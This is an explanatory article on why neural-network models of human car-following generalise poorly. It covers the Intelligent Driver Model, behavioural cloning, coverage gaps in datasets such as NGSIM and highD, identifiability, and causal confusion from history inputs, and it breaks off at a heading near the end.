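# Why neural network models of human car-following fail outside their training data, and what can be done about it

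## Car-following models and how neural networks learn them from recorded drivers

A car-following model predicts how a driver speeds up or brakes behind another vehicle in the same lane. The vehicle in front is the leader, and the vehicle whose driver the model imitates is the follower. Engineers have written such models since the 1950s, and for most of that time the models were short formulas with a few adjustable numbers. More recently, many researchers have used neural networks, which are functions with hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights, sometimes far more. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match recorded examples. These networks often reproduce everyday traffic more closely than the formulas do. But in traffic unlike their training data, they can brake far too late, and some hit the leader in simulation.

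Car-following models are a basic part of traffic simulation, where software moves each vehicle separately and engineers study how jams and stop-and-go waves form. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, already relies on basic car-following principles, according to the review *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023). A newer use is testing automated vehicles in simulated human traffic. Popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). A replayed car cannot react, so if the automated vehicle brakes where the recorded one did not, the replayed car behind it keeps going. Testers therefore want simulated drivers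 who behave like people and also respond to what happens in front of them.

### From a state to a trajectory

Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, write the follower's acceleration as a function of three quantities, which together make up the state:

- the gap *s*, from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper;
- the follower's speed *v*;
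- the closing speed Δv, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's and is positive when the gap is shrinking.

*TransFollower* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the two speeds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Anyone who merges recordings that use different sign conventions without converting them will train a network on leaders that seem to pull away when they are getting closer.

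The output is an acceleration, negative for braking. To turn accelerations into a trajectory, a simulation holds each one constant over a short time step Δt and applies three update equations, given here as in the online guide *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*:

new speed = v + acceleration × Δt

new position = x + v × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt²

new gap = leader's new position − follower's new position − leader's length

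Here *x* is the position of the follower's front bumper. The leader's movement comes from a recording or from another copy of the model. The new gap and the two new speeds become the model's next input. Because each input depends partly on the previous output, small errors can grow from step to step.

If the first equation would give a negative speed, the simulation sets the speed to zero and moves the car forward only by the distance it needs to stop. Otherwise, cars at the back of a queue would start to roll backwards. The same rule applies whether the car-following model is a neural network or a formula.

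### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula that most often serves as the yardstick for neural networks is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) set it out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a study of motorway jams in Germany. In its usual form it reads:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²]

d = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

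The first part of the bracket, 1 − (v / v₀)⁴, describes driving on an empty road. The car accelerates from a standstill at its maximum rate *a*, and the acceleration falls to zero as the speed reaches v₀, the driver's desired speed. The exponent sets how the acceleration falls as the car speeds up. With an exponent of 1 it would fall steadily from the start, and with a very large exponent the car would accelerate at its full rate until it reached v₀. Treiber and colleagues chose 4 as a realistic value in between.

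The other part, (d / s)², is the braking term, which compares the actual gap *s* with a desired gap *d* (written *s*\* in the original papers). The desired gap is the sum of s₀, the distance drivers leave when standing in a queue; v × T, the distance the car covers during the time headway *T*; and a third term that grows when the follower is closing in and turns negative when the leader is pulling away. The parameter *b* in the third term is the deceleration a driver finds comfortable.

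Take a driver with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time headway of 1 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 1.63 m/s². The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind its leader.

| | Leader also at 20 m/s | Leader at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0 m/s | 5 m/s |
| (v / v₀)⁴ | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Desired gap d | 22 m | 67.8 m |
| (d / s)² | 0.538 | 5.11 |
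| Acceleration | +0.19 m/s² | −3.1 m/s² |

When the speeds are equal, the follower moves slightly closer, because the equilibrium gap for these parameters is about 24.6 m. A closing speed of 5 m/s triples the desired gap and produces firm braking. After one time step of 0.1 s, the follower has slowed from 20 to about 19.7 m/s and the gap has shrunk from 30 to about 29.5 m, and the calculation repeats from these new values. This braking is much firmer than necessary, since a steady deceleration of 0.42 m/s² would be just enough to avoid contact if the leader holds its 15 m/s.

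The formula also produces braking for a standing queue, even if nobody has recorded a driver approaching one. Suppose the same driver, still at 20 m/s, approaches such a queue. At 200 m, a constant deceleration of 1 m/s² would be enough to stop in time, and the IDM brakes at only about 0.2 m/s². At 100 m, the required deceleration has risen to 2 m/s², above the comfortable value, and the IDM brakes at about 2.5 m/s², harder than necessary. Treiber and colleagues designed the model to brake gently while the situation is under control and to overreact once it is not, which keeps it free of collisions. The exact numbers are less trustworthy than this pattern. At 50 m, the formula gives almost 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

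Researchers calibrate the IDM by fitting its five parameters to recorded trajectories. Kesting and Treiber did this for three drives through Stuttgart, and the calibrated model still had errors of 11% to 29% in the gap. They attributed much of this error to drivers whose behavior changes from one minute to the next. Five fixed values cannot reproduce such changes, and errors of this size are one reason researchers looked for more flexible models.

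### Copying drivers as a regression problem

The standard way to train a neural network to model car-following is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of learning from demonstrations. Rahmani and colleagues describe it as plain supervised learning, in which the network trains on pairs of a state and the action the human took in it, and learns to output the action given the state.

Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, show how to get such pairs from the recorded positions of leader and follower. The rate of change of position gives speed, and the rate of change of speed gives acceleration. Mo, Shi and Di pair the state at each time step with the acceleration at the next one, shuffle the pairs to remove their time order, and split them into training, validation and test sets. At ten positions per second, an error of one centimetre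 in a single position shifts the computed acceleration at that moment by 2 m/s², so the position data usually need smoothing first.

If xᵢ is a recorded state, yᵢ the acceleration that followed it, and f the network, training looks for the weights that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over all N pairs:

loss = (1 / N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

This is ordinary regression, like fitting a line through points. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Mo and colleagues stop training when the validation error stops improving, because beyond that point a network starts to fit the noise in its examples.

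They calibrate the IDM by minimising the same squared error on the same kind of pairs, so the two methods differ only in which functions they allow. The IDM has five adjustable parameters, and whatever their values, the model still brakes when closing fast on a slower car. A network's weights don't guarantee this. With enough of them, the network can fit almost any function, including habits of real drivers that the IDM misses and behaviour that no real driver would show. Only the data constrain which function it learns. Mo and colleagues accordingly describe neural models as needing a lot of data and as more vulnerable than formulas to noise and unseen situations.

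### From small networks to transformers

The review by Zhang and colleagues traces neural car-following back to 1998, when Kehtarnavaz and colleagues installed a small neural network on real vehicles in place of a conventional controller. In 2007 Panwai and Dia trained a network to map a driver's perceptions to actions. Most of these early models were feedforward networks, which use a few layers to compute an acceleration or a speed from the current state. Around 2012 and 2013 several groups added the driver's reaction delay, since people respond to what they saw a moment ago.

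A plain network that receives only the current state can't account for how the driver got there. Zhu and colleagues point out that different histories can lead to the same state, and drivers may react differently in each. A follower 25 m behind a leader at equal speed may have been cruising for a minute, or may have just finished braking hard. Recurrent networks address this by processing a sequence step by step and keeping a memory of earlier steps. From about 2016 researchers used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have internal gates that control what the memory keeps and are easier to train on long sequences. They later used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a lighter variant. In 2020 Ma and Qu moved from predicting one step to predicting several accelerations at once, to allow for reaction delay.

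Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on car-following events from 60 drivers in Shanghai. A transformer weighs all the moments in a sequence against each other instead of processing them in order. The model predicted the follower's next eleven seconds from four seconds of history. The test error, the sum of the squared errors in gap and speed, was 8.07 for the transformer, 22.5 for the IDM, 31.8 for an LSTM and 50.6 for a plain network.

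These figures need careful interpretation. The transformer and the LSTM received the leader's speed for the whole eleven seconds in advance, which suits reconstructing a recorded trip, but no car on the road has that information. The plain network also received the leader's future speed but did not receive the gap, so its poor score is weak evidence about small networks in general. The test events also came from the same 60 drivers as the training events.

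In a broader comparison, *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a plain network, an LSTM and the IDM on six sets of recordings. Both networks had smaller gap errors than the IDM on all six, but over roughly 12,000 test events the plain network caused 464 simulated collisions and the LSTM 343, while the IDM caused none. Here too the test events came from the same recordings as the training events, so unfamiliar roads cannot explain the crashes.

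No architecture has replaced the others. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) still compares plain, convolutional, LSTM and transformer networks, all trained to minimize squared acceleration error, though it models automated shuttles instead of human drivers.

### Too few samples and missing situations

Two different faults can make a cloned network fail outside the traffic it was trained on, and people tend to describe both as a need for more data.

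One problem is that rare events provide too few samples. A commuter's car that records every trip for a month might capture almost nothing but steady following, with three emergency stops. Those stops hardly affect the loss. If 10 out of 100,000 training pairs show hard braking and the network is wrong by 3 m/s² on every one of them, the mean squared error rises by only 0.0009 m²/s⁴. Training therefore does little to correct these errors, and ten noisy examples would provide little basis for a correction anyway.

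The other fault is a situation missing from the training data. For example, a network trained only on recordings of a driver on a freely flowing motorway might then have to follow a car up to a red light. No term in the loss involves a leader coming to a stop, so training does not favour a network that brakes at the light over one that fits the motorway data equally well but does not brake. What the network does there depends on arbitrary factors, such as its starting weights and how the function it has learned extends beyond the recorded data.

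Missing situations can also distort the calibration of formulas. In two of Kesting and Treiber's three Stuttgart recordings, traffic always held the driver up, so the driver never accelerated to a freely chosen speed. Calibration then returned a desired speed of about 250 km/h, the highest value the search allowed. In the third recording, where the driver did reach a freely chosen speed, it returned 58 km/h. For the other two, the fit hardly changed for any desired speed between 60 and 250 km/h, so the error measure didn't reveal the problem. The problem was still easy to spot because it affected only one parameter with a plain meaning, and 250 km/h is absurd on a city street. In a neural network, the same gap in the data doesn't produce an obviously wrong value that a person could notice.

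A situation can also be missing from the data when each of its elements is common. Recordings may contain many short gaps in slow traffic and many long gaps at high speed, but no short gaps at high speed. The important property is therefore coverage, the part of the possible combinations of speed, gap and closing speed that the data contain. States that are absent from the training data and states that are very rare in it are both called out-of-distribution. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* that single datasets rarely capture the full range of real traffic, and that collecting broader ones is expensive and hard to scale.

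The two faults call for different responses. Another year of the commuter's trips would probably add a few dozen emergency stops, but no amount of extra recording on the open motorway would add a red light. This is a problem for anyone who tests automated vehicles because, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, the rare cases for which recordings are usually unavailable matter most in a safety test.

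## Checking which driving situations the recordings contain

Before training a network, a modeller can count how often each driving situation occurs in the recordings to find which are missing or rare. Counting both before and after the usual cleaning is worthwhile because the cleaning removes some situations altogether.

### The recordings most models learn from

Much car-following research relies on 90 minutes of traffic from 2005, when the US government's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM) filmed two Californian motorways from the tops of tall buildings. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes 45 minutes of an April afternoon on about 500 m of road in Emeryville, filmed by seven cameras. The agency's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes 45 minutes of a June morning on 640 m of motorway in Los Angeles. Both recordings run from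 the build-up of congestion to full congestion, so they contain little free-flowing traffic.

Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, describe NGSIM as widely used in research on traffic flow and driver models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still compared car-following models on both NGSIM motorways, along with one German dataset. But a model described as "trained on NGSIM" may have been trained on much less than the full 90 minutes. Chen and colleagues took the NGSIM events in their FollowNet benchmark from a single 15-minute recording, made on Interstate 80 just after 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-Following Models* (2016) used the same 15 minutes.

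| Recordings | Place and amount | Road | Method | Samples per second | Events in FollowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | Emeryville, California; 45 minutes | Motorway, about 500 m | Cameras on a building | 10 | 1,930 |
| NGSIM US-101 | Los Angeles; 45 minutes | Motorway, about 640 m | Cameras on a building | 10 | none |
| highD | Six sites near Cologne; 16.5 hours | Motorway, about 420 m | Drone | 25 | 12,540 |
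| SPMD | United States | Listed as urban streets | Cameras and GPS in cars | 10 | 40,905 |
| Waymo | United States; 1,950 scenes of 20 s | Urban, suburban and highway | Cameras and lidar on automated cars | 10 | 1,440 |
| Lyft | United States; over 170,000 scenes of about 25 s | Urban streets | Cameras and lidar on automated cars | 10 | 24,093 |

The raw NGSIM files contain gross errors. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (Treiber and Kesting, 2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps, implausible accelerations and vehicles that jump forwards, backwards or sideways. Krajewski and colleagues also report collisions in the data that never happened. Both FollowNet and the 2016 calibration study therefore used a reconstructed version of the Interstate 80 data.

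The drone recordings in highD are much cleaner, with a position error of about 10 cm, the size of one pixel on the road. But at 25 frames per second, a 10 cm error in a single frame would shift the computed acceleration by 125 m/s². The published accelerations therefore depend heavily on smoothing, which flattens short, hard braking along with the noise. Treiber and Kesting fitted the IDM to the accelerations of one city drive after averaging the data over increasingly wide windows. The fitted comfortable deceleration fell from 1.47 m/s² without smoothing to 1.03 m/s² with a two-second window and 0.62 m/s² with a five-second window.

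SPMD stands for Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a US Department of Transportation trial of radio communication between vehicles. Chen and colleagues list its roads as urban streets, but the speeds they extracted cluster around 60 and 110 km/h. The cluster around 110 km/h suggests motorway driving, so checking a dataset's road label without also checking its speeds is not enough.

The Waymo and Lyft events include automated cars, sometimes as the follower, so anyone modelling human drivers must first separate out the events with an automated follower. The Shanghai recordings that Zhu and colleagues used for their transformer are closer to SPMD because they follow 60 drivers on their trips. A drone or rooftop camera instead records everyone who crosses one short stretch of road. Following a driver for longer makes it more likely that the recordings show that person in several kinds of traffic.

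Emergencies are scarce in all of these datasets. The vehicles in highD covered 45,000 km, about as far as three or four private cars go in a year, and the drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On another American motorway, *EnduRL* (2023) found accelerations in dense traffic reaching about 3 m/s² in either direction, while the IDM mostly stayed within 0.5 m/s² in simulation at the same densities. But a car on dry asphalt can brake at more than 6 m/s². Larger collections are more likely to include emergencies. Krajewski and colleagues mention a European trial with about 1,200 drivers and 35 million km, and an American study with 3,150 volunteers, but neither is freely available to the public.

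### What the extraction rules remove

Before training a model, researchers extract the parts of the recordings in which one car clearly follows another. The rules they use to select these parts also determine which driving situations remain in the training data.

In FollowNet, an event must last at least 15 seconds behind the same leader, with no more than 2 m of sideways distance between the two cars. To keep the highD events representative and comparable, Chen and colleagues also drop any event with an average speed below 2 m/s or more than five seconds below 0.2 m/s. This rule discards whole events, so if a driver brakes for a queue and then stops in it for six seconds, the braking is lost too. They filter the Lyft data for long slow or stopped periods as well.

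The 15-second rule also removes fast traffic. A car that stays in view for 15 seconds on a 420 m stretch averages at most 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h. The median vehicle in highD is visible for only 13.6 seconds, so the rule excludes more than half of all vehicles, and these are the faster ones. This probably explains why the highD speeds in FollowNet centre on about 80 km/h, when a vehicle crossing 420 m in the median time averages about 110 km/h. Chen and colleagues obtained 12,540 events from 110,000 vehicles, roughly one for every nine. After filtering, a motorway dataset lacks both queues and fast traffic. highD had few queues to begin with, since *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) describes it as mainly a collection of higher-speed scenarios and recommends a similar dataset with traffic jams for work on low speeds.

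For Interstate 80, the 2016 calibration study used only trajectories lasting more than 30 seconds. Over 500 m, that excludes every vehicle averaging more than about 60 km/h. The study also cut the first and last five seconds of each trajectory. It left out the carpool lane and the lane next to the on-ramp, where vehicles are most likely to merge and suddenly leave a driver with a very short gap.

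*EnduRL* accepts events of just over five seconds but drops every moment when the follower moves at less than 10% of the speed limit. The stated purpose is to exclude approaches to stationary traffic. It also drops gaps of 124 m or more. The IDM driver in the earlier example began braking for a standing queue at 200 m, so the two rules together would remove both the beginning and the end of that approach. A rule that kept only passenger cars would also remove about 20,000 trucks from highD, and trucks are often the slow leaders that faster cars close in on.

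The 2016 study argues that short trajectories do not represent the properties of a car-following model well enough, and one NGSIM trajectory in Treiber and Kesting supports this. Within 52 seconds on a city street with traffic lights, the driver accelerates freely, cruises, approaches a standing vehicle from far away, accelerates behind a leader, follows steadily, slows down and stops. Treiber and Kesting could estimate all five IDM parameters from the full 52 seconds, but from the last 36 seconds alone they could find only lower limits for the desired speed and the maximum acceleration. Those 36 seconds would have passed either length rule, so a minimum length does not ensure that an event is varied.

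These filtering rules matter for a neural network because they can remove every sample of a situation that was already rare in the recordings. The modeller may not notice, because the filter ran before anyone looked at the data.

### A coverage audit

An audit begins by checking that the data are consistent, since impossible values would otherwise fill cells that no real driver visited. Treiber and Kesting recommend keeping only the quantities that the sensors measured directly and computing the rest from them. The measured quantities are positions for NGSIM, and speed and gap for a car with a range sensor. The gap must also shrink at the closing speed. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on SPMD, comparing the measured gap with the one implied by the relative speed.

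The modeller then divides speed, gap and closing speed into bands, so that every combination of three bands forms a cell. The following grid is one workable choice:

- seven speed bands of 5 m/s each, from 0 to 35 m/s;
- six gap bands, with limits at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 m;
- six closing-speed bands, with limits at −5, −1, 1, 5 and 10 m/s.

This makes 252 cells. Eighteen of them can only occur if the leader reverses, because otherwise the closing speed cannot exceed the follower's speed. In some others, no driver could prevent a collision. If the leader holds its speed, the follower must brake with a constant deceleration of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap to avoid contact. Closing at 12 m/s from 4 m away would require 18 m/s², which is beyond any ordinary car. The modeller excludes the impossible cells and separately marks those where a collision is unavoidable.

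For each remaining cell, the modeller counts the samples and the distinct drivers who contributed them. The sample count alone is misleading, because at ten samples per second one driver who spends half a minute in a cell adds 300 nearly identical rows. When Treiber and Kesting kept only one in ten of their samples from a city drive, the fitted IDM parameters barely changed. Three thousand samples from 200 drivers are better evidence of how people behave in a cell than the same number from four drivers, which describe only those four people's habits. Any minimum, such as 20 drivers per cell, is a judgement call, but writing one down in advance makes it harder to accept a cell with too few drivers.

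The Lyft data are one of the largest sources in FollowNet by number of events, with more than 24,000. But most of those events have a closing speed of about 1 m/s or less in either direction, so the samples are concentrated in a small part of the grid.

Three quantities do not fully describe a driving situation. A car at 20 m/s, 22 m behind a leader at the same speed, falls in the same cell whether the leader is cruising or has just started braking hard. It therefore helps to divide the data by the leader's deceleration too, for example into bands of up to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 6 and above 6 m/s². For a network that receives several seconds of history, the modeller would ideally count whole sequences, but no grid of this size can do that.

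Labelling the driving regimes partly makes up for this. Treiber and Kesting propose the criteria below and apply them to two drives through a German city. They set the limits for speed, acceleration, standing gap and time gap (the gap divided by the speed) from the data.

| Regime | Criterion | First drive | Third drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | High speed, long time gap, little acceleration | 0% | 5% |
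| Free acceleration | Long time gap, clear acceleration | 16% | 8% |
| Approaching | Slower leader, long time gap, needs clear braking to avoid contact | 2% | 3% |
| Standing | Very small gap | 4% | 15% |
| Following | Short time gap and none of the above | 72% | 65% |
| Inconsistent | Everything else | 3% | 4% |

A small percentage of a recording can be very little data. The third drive lasted 300 seconds, so 3% of it is about nine seconds. Treiber and Kesting found only one approach in the drive, during which the driver slowed at about 0.5 m/s². When they fitted the IDM to the gaps of this drive, they got a comfortable deceleration of 0.65 m/s². This was lower than they expected, and they suggest it may be because the drive contained too few approaches.

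The scheme also has no label for emergency braking. If a leader brakes hard just in front of a follower, the time gap is short, so the criteria label the moment "following", the same as the calmest driving in the data. An audit for a neural network should add an emergency-braking regime, for example all moments when the follower brakes, or would have to brake, at more than 4 m/s².

The audit's final output is a list of empty cells and missing regimes, with the reason for each. Comparing counts before and after extraction shows which cells the extraction rules emptied, and the modeller can often refill those by relaxing a rule. Cells that were already empty before extraction need new recordings or artificial examples.

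### Why a good fit does not reveal a missing regime

Gaps in the data do not necessarily show up as a poor fit. Sharma, Zheng and Bhaskar (2019), in *Is more always better?*, calibrated two formulas, the IDM and Newell's model, mainly on synthetic trajectories that contained different numbers of driving regimes. In Newell's model, the follower repeats the leader's path with a fixed shift in time and space. The number of regimes in a trajectory had no effect on the calibration error, although some individual regimes did, such as standing still for the IDM.

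The difference appeared in validation, where averaged parameters from the more complete trajectories gave smaller errors than those from less complete ones. A modeller who looks only at the calibration error would therefore have no reason to prefer the more complete data. Synthetic trajectories make the result easier to interpret because the researchers control exactly which regimes are present, but real drivers are less regular than any formula. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Feature-Sharing Auto-Regressive Neural Network for Enhanced Car-Following Model Calibration*, likewise describe existing calibration methods as often inaccurate when regimes are missing.

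If a recording lacks some driving situations, a formula's user can at least partly compensate by setting the affected parameters by hand. Treiber and Kesting's first drive had no cruising and almost no approaching, and an unrestricted fit of the IDM returned a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h and a comfortable deceleration of 6.9 m/s². They then fixed the desired speed at twice the highest recorded speed and the comfortable deceleration at twice the hardest recorded braking, and fitted only the other three parameters. The time headway moved from 1.03 to 1.02 s, the minimum gap moved from 2.25 to 2.26 m, and the maximum acceleration stayed at 1.22 m/s². Fixing the two values did not harm the other estimates because the data contained no information about those two parameters.

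Treiber and Kesting could do this because they associate each IDM parameter with a particular kind of driving. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that more than one parameter determines the IDM's acceleration in the different regimes, so parameters and regimes do not match one to one. The formula partly supports this, because the maximum acceleration multiplies everything else in it. The remedy still worked on this drive, but a neural network has no such parameters to fix by hand.

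### When different drivers fit the same data

Identifiability is the property that the data fix a unique answer. If a model is not identifiable from certain recordings, several versions of it fit them equally well, and the fit gives no reason to choose one over another. A very simple follower makes the problem visible:

acceleration = k₁ × (s − s₀ − T × v) − k₂ × Δv

The symbols *s*, *v* and Δv mean the same as in the IDM. The driver wants a gap of s₀ + T × v. The parameter k₁ sets how strongly the driver corrects a gap that is too large or too small, and k₂ sets how strongly the driver reacts to closing in on the car ahead.

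Suppose the recordings only show this driver following a leader at a constant 20 m/s. The gap stays at 22 m, and the closing speed and acceleration are zero. Both k₁ and k₂ multiply zero, so any values of k₁ and k₂ fit the data. The other two parameters must satisfy s₀ + 20 × T = 22, but many pairs do, such as s₀ = 2 m with T = 1 s or s₀ = 12 m with T = 0.5 s.

Recordings at a second constant speed determine T and s₀. If the same driver keeps a 12 m gap at 10 m/s, the gap grows by 10 m when the speed grows by 10 m/s, so T is 1 s and s₀ is 2 m. But the acceleration is still zero throughout, so k₁ and k₂ remain undetermined. Adding more constant speeds doesn't help determine them, even if the recordings fill cells across the whole range of speeds.

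A neural network trained on such data can reach a loss of exactly zero by always outputting zero. Now let the leader brake at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, with the follower 22 m behind. The network keeps its speed, the leader loses ½ × 6 × t² metres relative to it, and the gap is gone after about 2.7 seconds. Two linear followers with s₀ = 2 m and T = 1 s fit the settled data just as perfectly and do quite different things:

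| Model | Error on the settled data | When the leader brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Network that always outputs zero | 0 | Hits the leader after 2.7 s, 16 m/s faster than it |
| k₁ = 0.02, k₂ = 0.2 | 0 | Brakes weakly and hits it after 3.0 s, 13 m/s faster |
| k₂ = 1, any k₁ | 0 | Brakes at up to 5.8 m/s² and stops 2 m behind |

The example is artificial, but real recordings come close to it. Treiber and Kesting point out that an IDM with its maximum acceleration set to zero fits the recorded accelerations of a city drive reasonably well, even though it ignores the leader and never changes speed. The problem shows up only in a simulation of the whole drive, where such a car can crash.

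*Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) proved the general result for nearly the same linear follower, without the s₀ term. If the leader holds one speed and the follower starts at its desired gap and the leader's speed, k₁ and k₂ cannot be uniquely estimated from the data. They generally can be if the leader's speed changes. They generally can be, too, if the follower starts at the wrong gap or speed, because both values can then be worked out from how the driver settles.

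If the data contain no noise, a few moments of driving can be enough to determine k₁ and k₂. Suppose s₀ and T are known. If the gap is exactly right, the follower is closing at 2 m/s and the driver brakes at 1 m/s², k₂ must be 0.5. If the speeds are equal, the gap is 5 m too short and the driver brakes at 0.5 m/s², k₁ must be 0.1. The modeller needs data in which the gap error and the closing speed both vary, but not always together.

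Wang, Delle Monache and Work also found an exception in which even a varying leader does not help. It concerns a driver who starts at the desired gap and for whom k₂ equals 1 / T. The error in the gap, s − T × v, changes at the rate

−Δv − T × acceleration = −Δv + T × k₂ × Δv − T × k₁ × (s − T × v)

With k₂ = 1 / T, the two terms in Δv cancel. An error that starts at zero then stays at zero however the leader drives, so k₁, which multiplies the error, has no effect. The same is true of the safe driver in the last row of the table, which is why any k₁ will do there. An hour of stop-and-go traffic may therefore not show how such a driver would respond to a gap that is too short. Another car cutting in would show this at once, but a rule that ends each event when the leader changes can remove that moment from the data.

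Measurement errors make all of this harder. Real drivers never settle completely, so even steady motorway traffic contains a little information about k₁ and k₂, but the errors can hide it. In one example from Wang, Delle Monache and Work, k₁ is about 0.02 per second squared, so a gap that is 1 m too long changes the acceleration by only 0.02 m/s². At ten samples per second, a one-centimetre position error shifts the calculated acceleration by a hundred times as much. The three researchers also compared whole simulated trajectories, using small differences between them to represent measurement error. For all four car-following formulas they tested, including the IDM, they found clearly different parameter values that produced nearly the same trajectory.

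### Stop-and-go traffic in the training data

If recordings of steady traffic don't contain enough information to determine how a driver reacts, recordings of traffic that keeps speeding up and slowing down should help. Zhou, Peeta and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to behavioural cloning in *Implications of stop-and-go traffic on training learning-based car-following control*. They studied how the choice of leader trajectories for training a controller for connected and automated vehicles affects the controller in traffic conditions that differ from the training data. They described stop-and-go traffic by how the leader's speed changes.

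Theoretical analysis shows that stop-and-go traffic can make a cloned controller identifiable and improve its performance in different traffic conditions. Recordings of leaders driving at constant speed are not enough to make it identifiable. Stop-and-go traffic helps partly because it increases the variance in the training data, which helps the parameter estimates converge, just as widely spread points fix the slope of a line better than points bunched together. Numerical experiments agreed with the theory, and the study's conclusion is that behavioural cloning needs comprehensive training data to generalise. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error in simulation, did not need stop-and-go traffic in the study.

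This is a strong argument against filters that remove slow and stopped traffic. It also gives the Interstate 80 and US 101 recordings an advantage over highD, because they show congestion as it builds up, though their age and noise tend to obscure this. But a result about identifying a few parameters may not carry over to training a large network.

The data need to determine the network's output for each state, not its weights, which are never unique because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. In the linear follower, k₁ and k₂ are the same in every state, so data from gentle braking in a traffic jam also determine the response to an emergency stop. A flexible network has no such constraint. Stop-and-go recordings with decelerations up to 3 m/s² can determine its response to those decelerations without determining its response to a leader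 braking at 6 m/s².

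## Choosing inputs, network and training loss

A network may fail to brake even if its training recordings contain plenty of hard braking. During training it receives the true recorded state at every step, and some inputs let it predict the next acceleration accurately without responding to the vehicle ahead. The training loss and the size of the network cause further problems, and having too little data makes each of these problems worse.

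### Inputs that give away the answer

The most tempting extra input is the follower's previous acceleration. Suppose a driver starts to brake, and the acceleration falls steadily from 0 to −3 m/s² over 3 s. At ten samples per second, each acceleration differs from the one before by 0.1 m/s². A network that repeats the last recorded acceleration is wrong by only 0.1 m/s², a squared error of 0.01 m²/s⁴. A network that instead predicts the follower's braking from the leader's, and is typically wrong by 0.3 m/s², has a loss nine times as high.

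The copying network fails in closed-loop simulation. It starts at zero acceleration, receives that zero as its next input, and outputs zero again. It never starts to brake, because in the training data the recorded driver had always started braking first. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the simulated car hits it after 3.8 seconds, while travelling about 11 m/s faster.

Partial copying is also dangerous. Suppose a network's output is 95% the previous acceleration and 5% the correct response, and the correct response suddenly becomes braking at 5 m/s². After one second the network is braking at only 2 m/s². Faster sampling makes training more likely to produce copying, since at 25 samples per second the error from copying in the example drops to 0.04 m/s². Smoothing the data has a similar effect because it makes neighbouring accelerations more alike.

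De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the general problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. The light also predicts braking in held-out recordings, so the mistake shows up only when the network itself drives and that link no longer holds.

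De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of those without it, or never matched it. In the video game Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. The researchers also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two networks, identical except that one received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove little more than half as far as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely between runs.

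Also in 2019, Codevilla, López and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related failure in a simulated city. A car waiting at a red light almost always stays still from one moment to the next, so their network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem. A car-following network trained on queues could likewise stay stopped after its leader has driven off.

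Leaving out past acceleration does not fully solve the problem, because a network that receives two consecutive speeds can recover the acceleration by dividing their difference by the time step. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of causal confusion, in which a network given past observations learns to repeat the previous action. Removing the history also removes useful information, because drivers do react to what happened a second ago.

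Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, went further and removed the follower's own speed from the inputs of their cloned networks. They kept the gap, the closing speed and a measure of how fast the leader's image grows in the driver's view. But the gap a driver wants can depend on speed. For a driver who wants a 2 m gap plus one second of travel, a gap of 22 m is right at 20 m/s, 10 m too long at 10 m/s and 10 m too short at 30 m/s. If the closing speed is the same in all three cases, a network without the follower's speed has to produce the same output for each.

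Even so, their recurrent network predicted the next acceleration better than a plain feedforward network did on held-out vehicles from the same lanes, but had the largest position errors of the four models tested in closed-loop simulation. One possible reason is that changes in closing speed still reveal the follower's recent acceleration whenever the leader holds a steady speed, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

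### What an importance ranking shows

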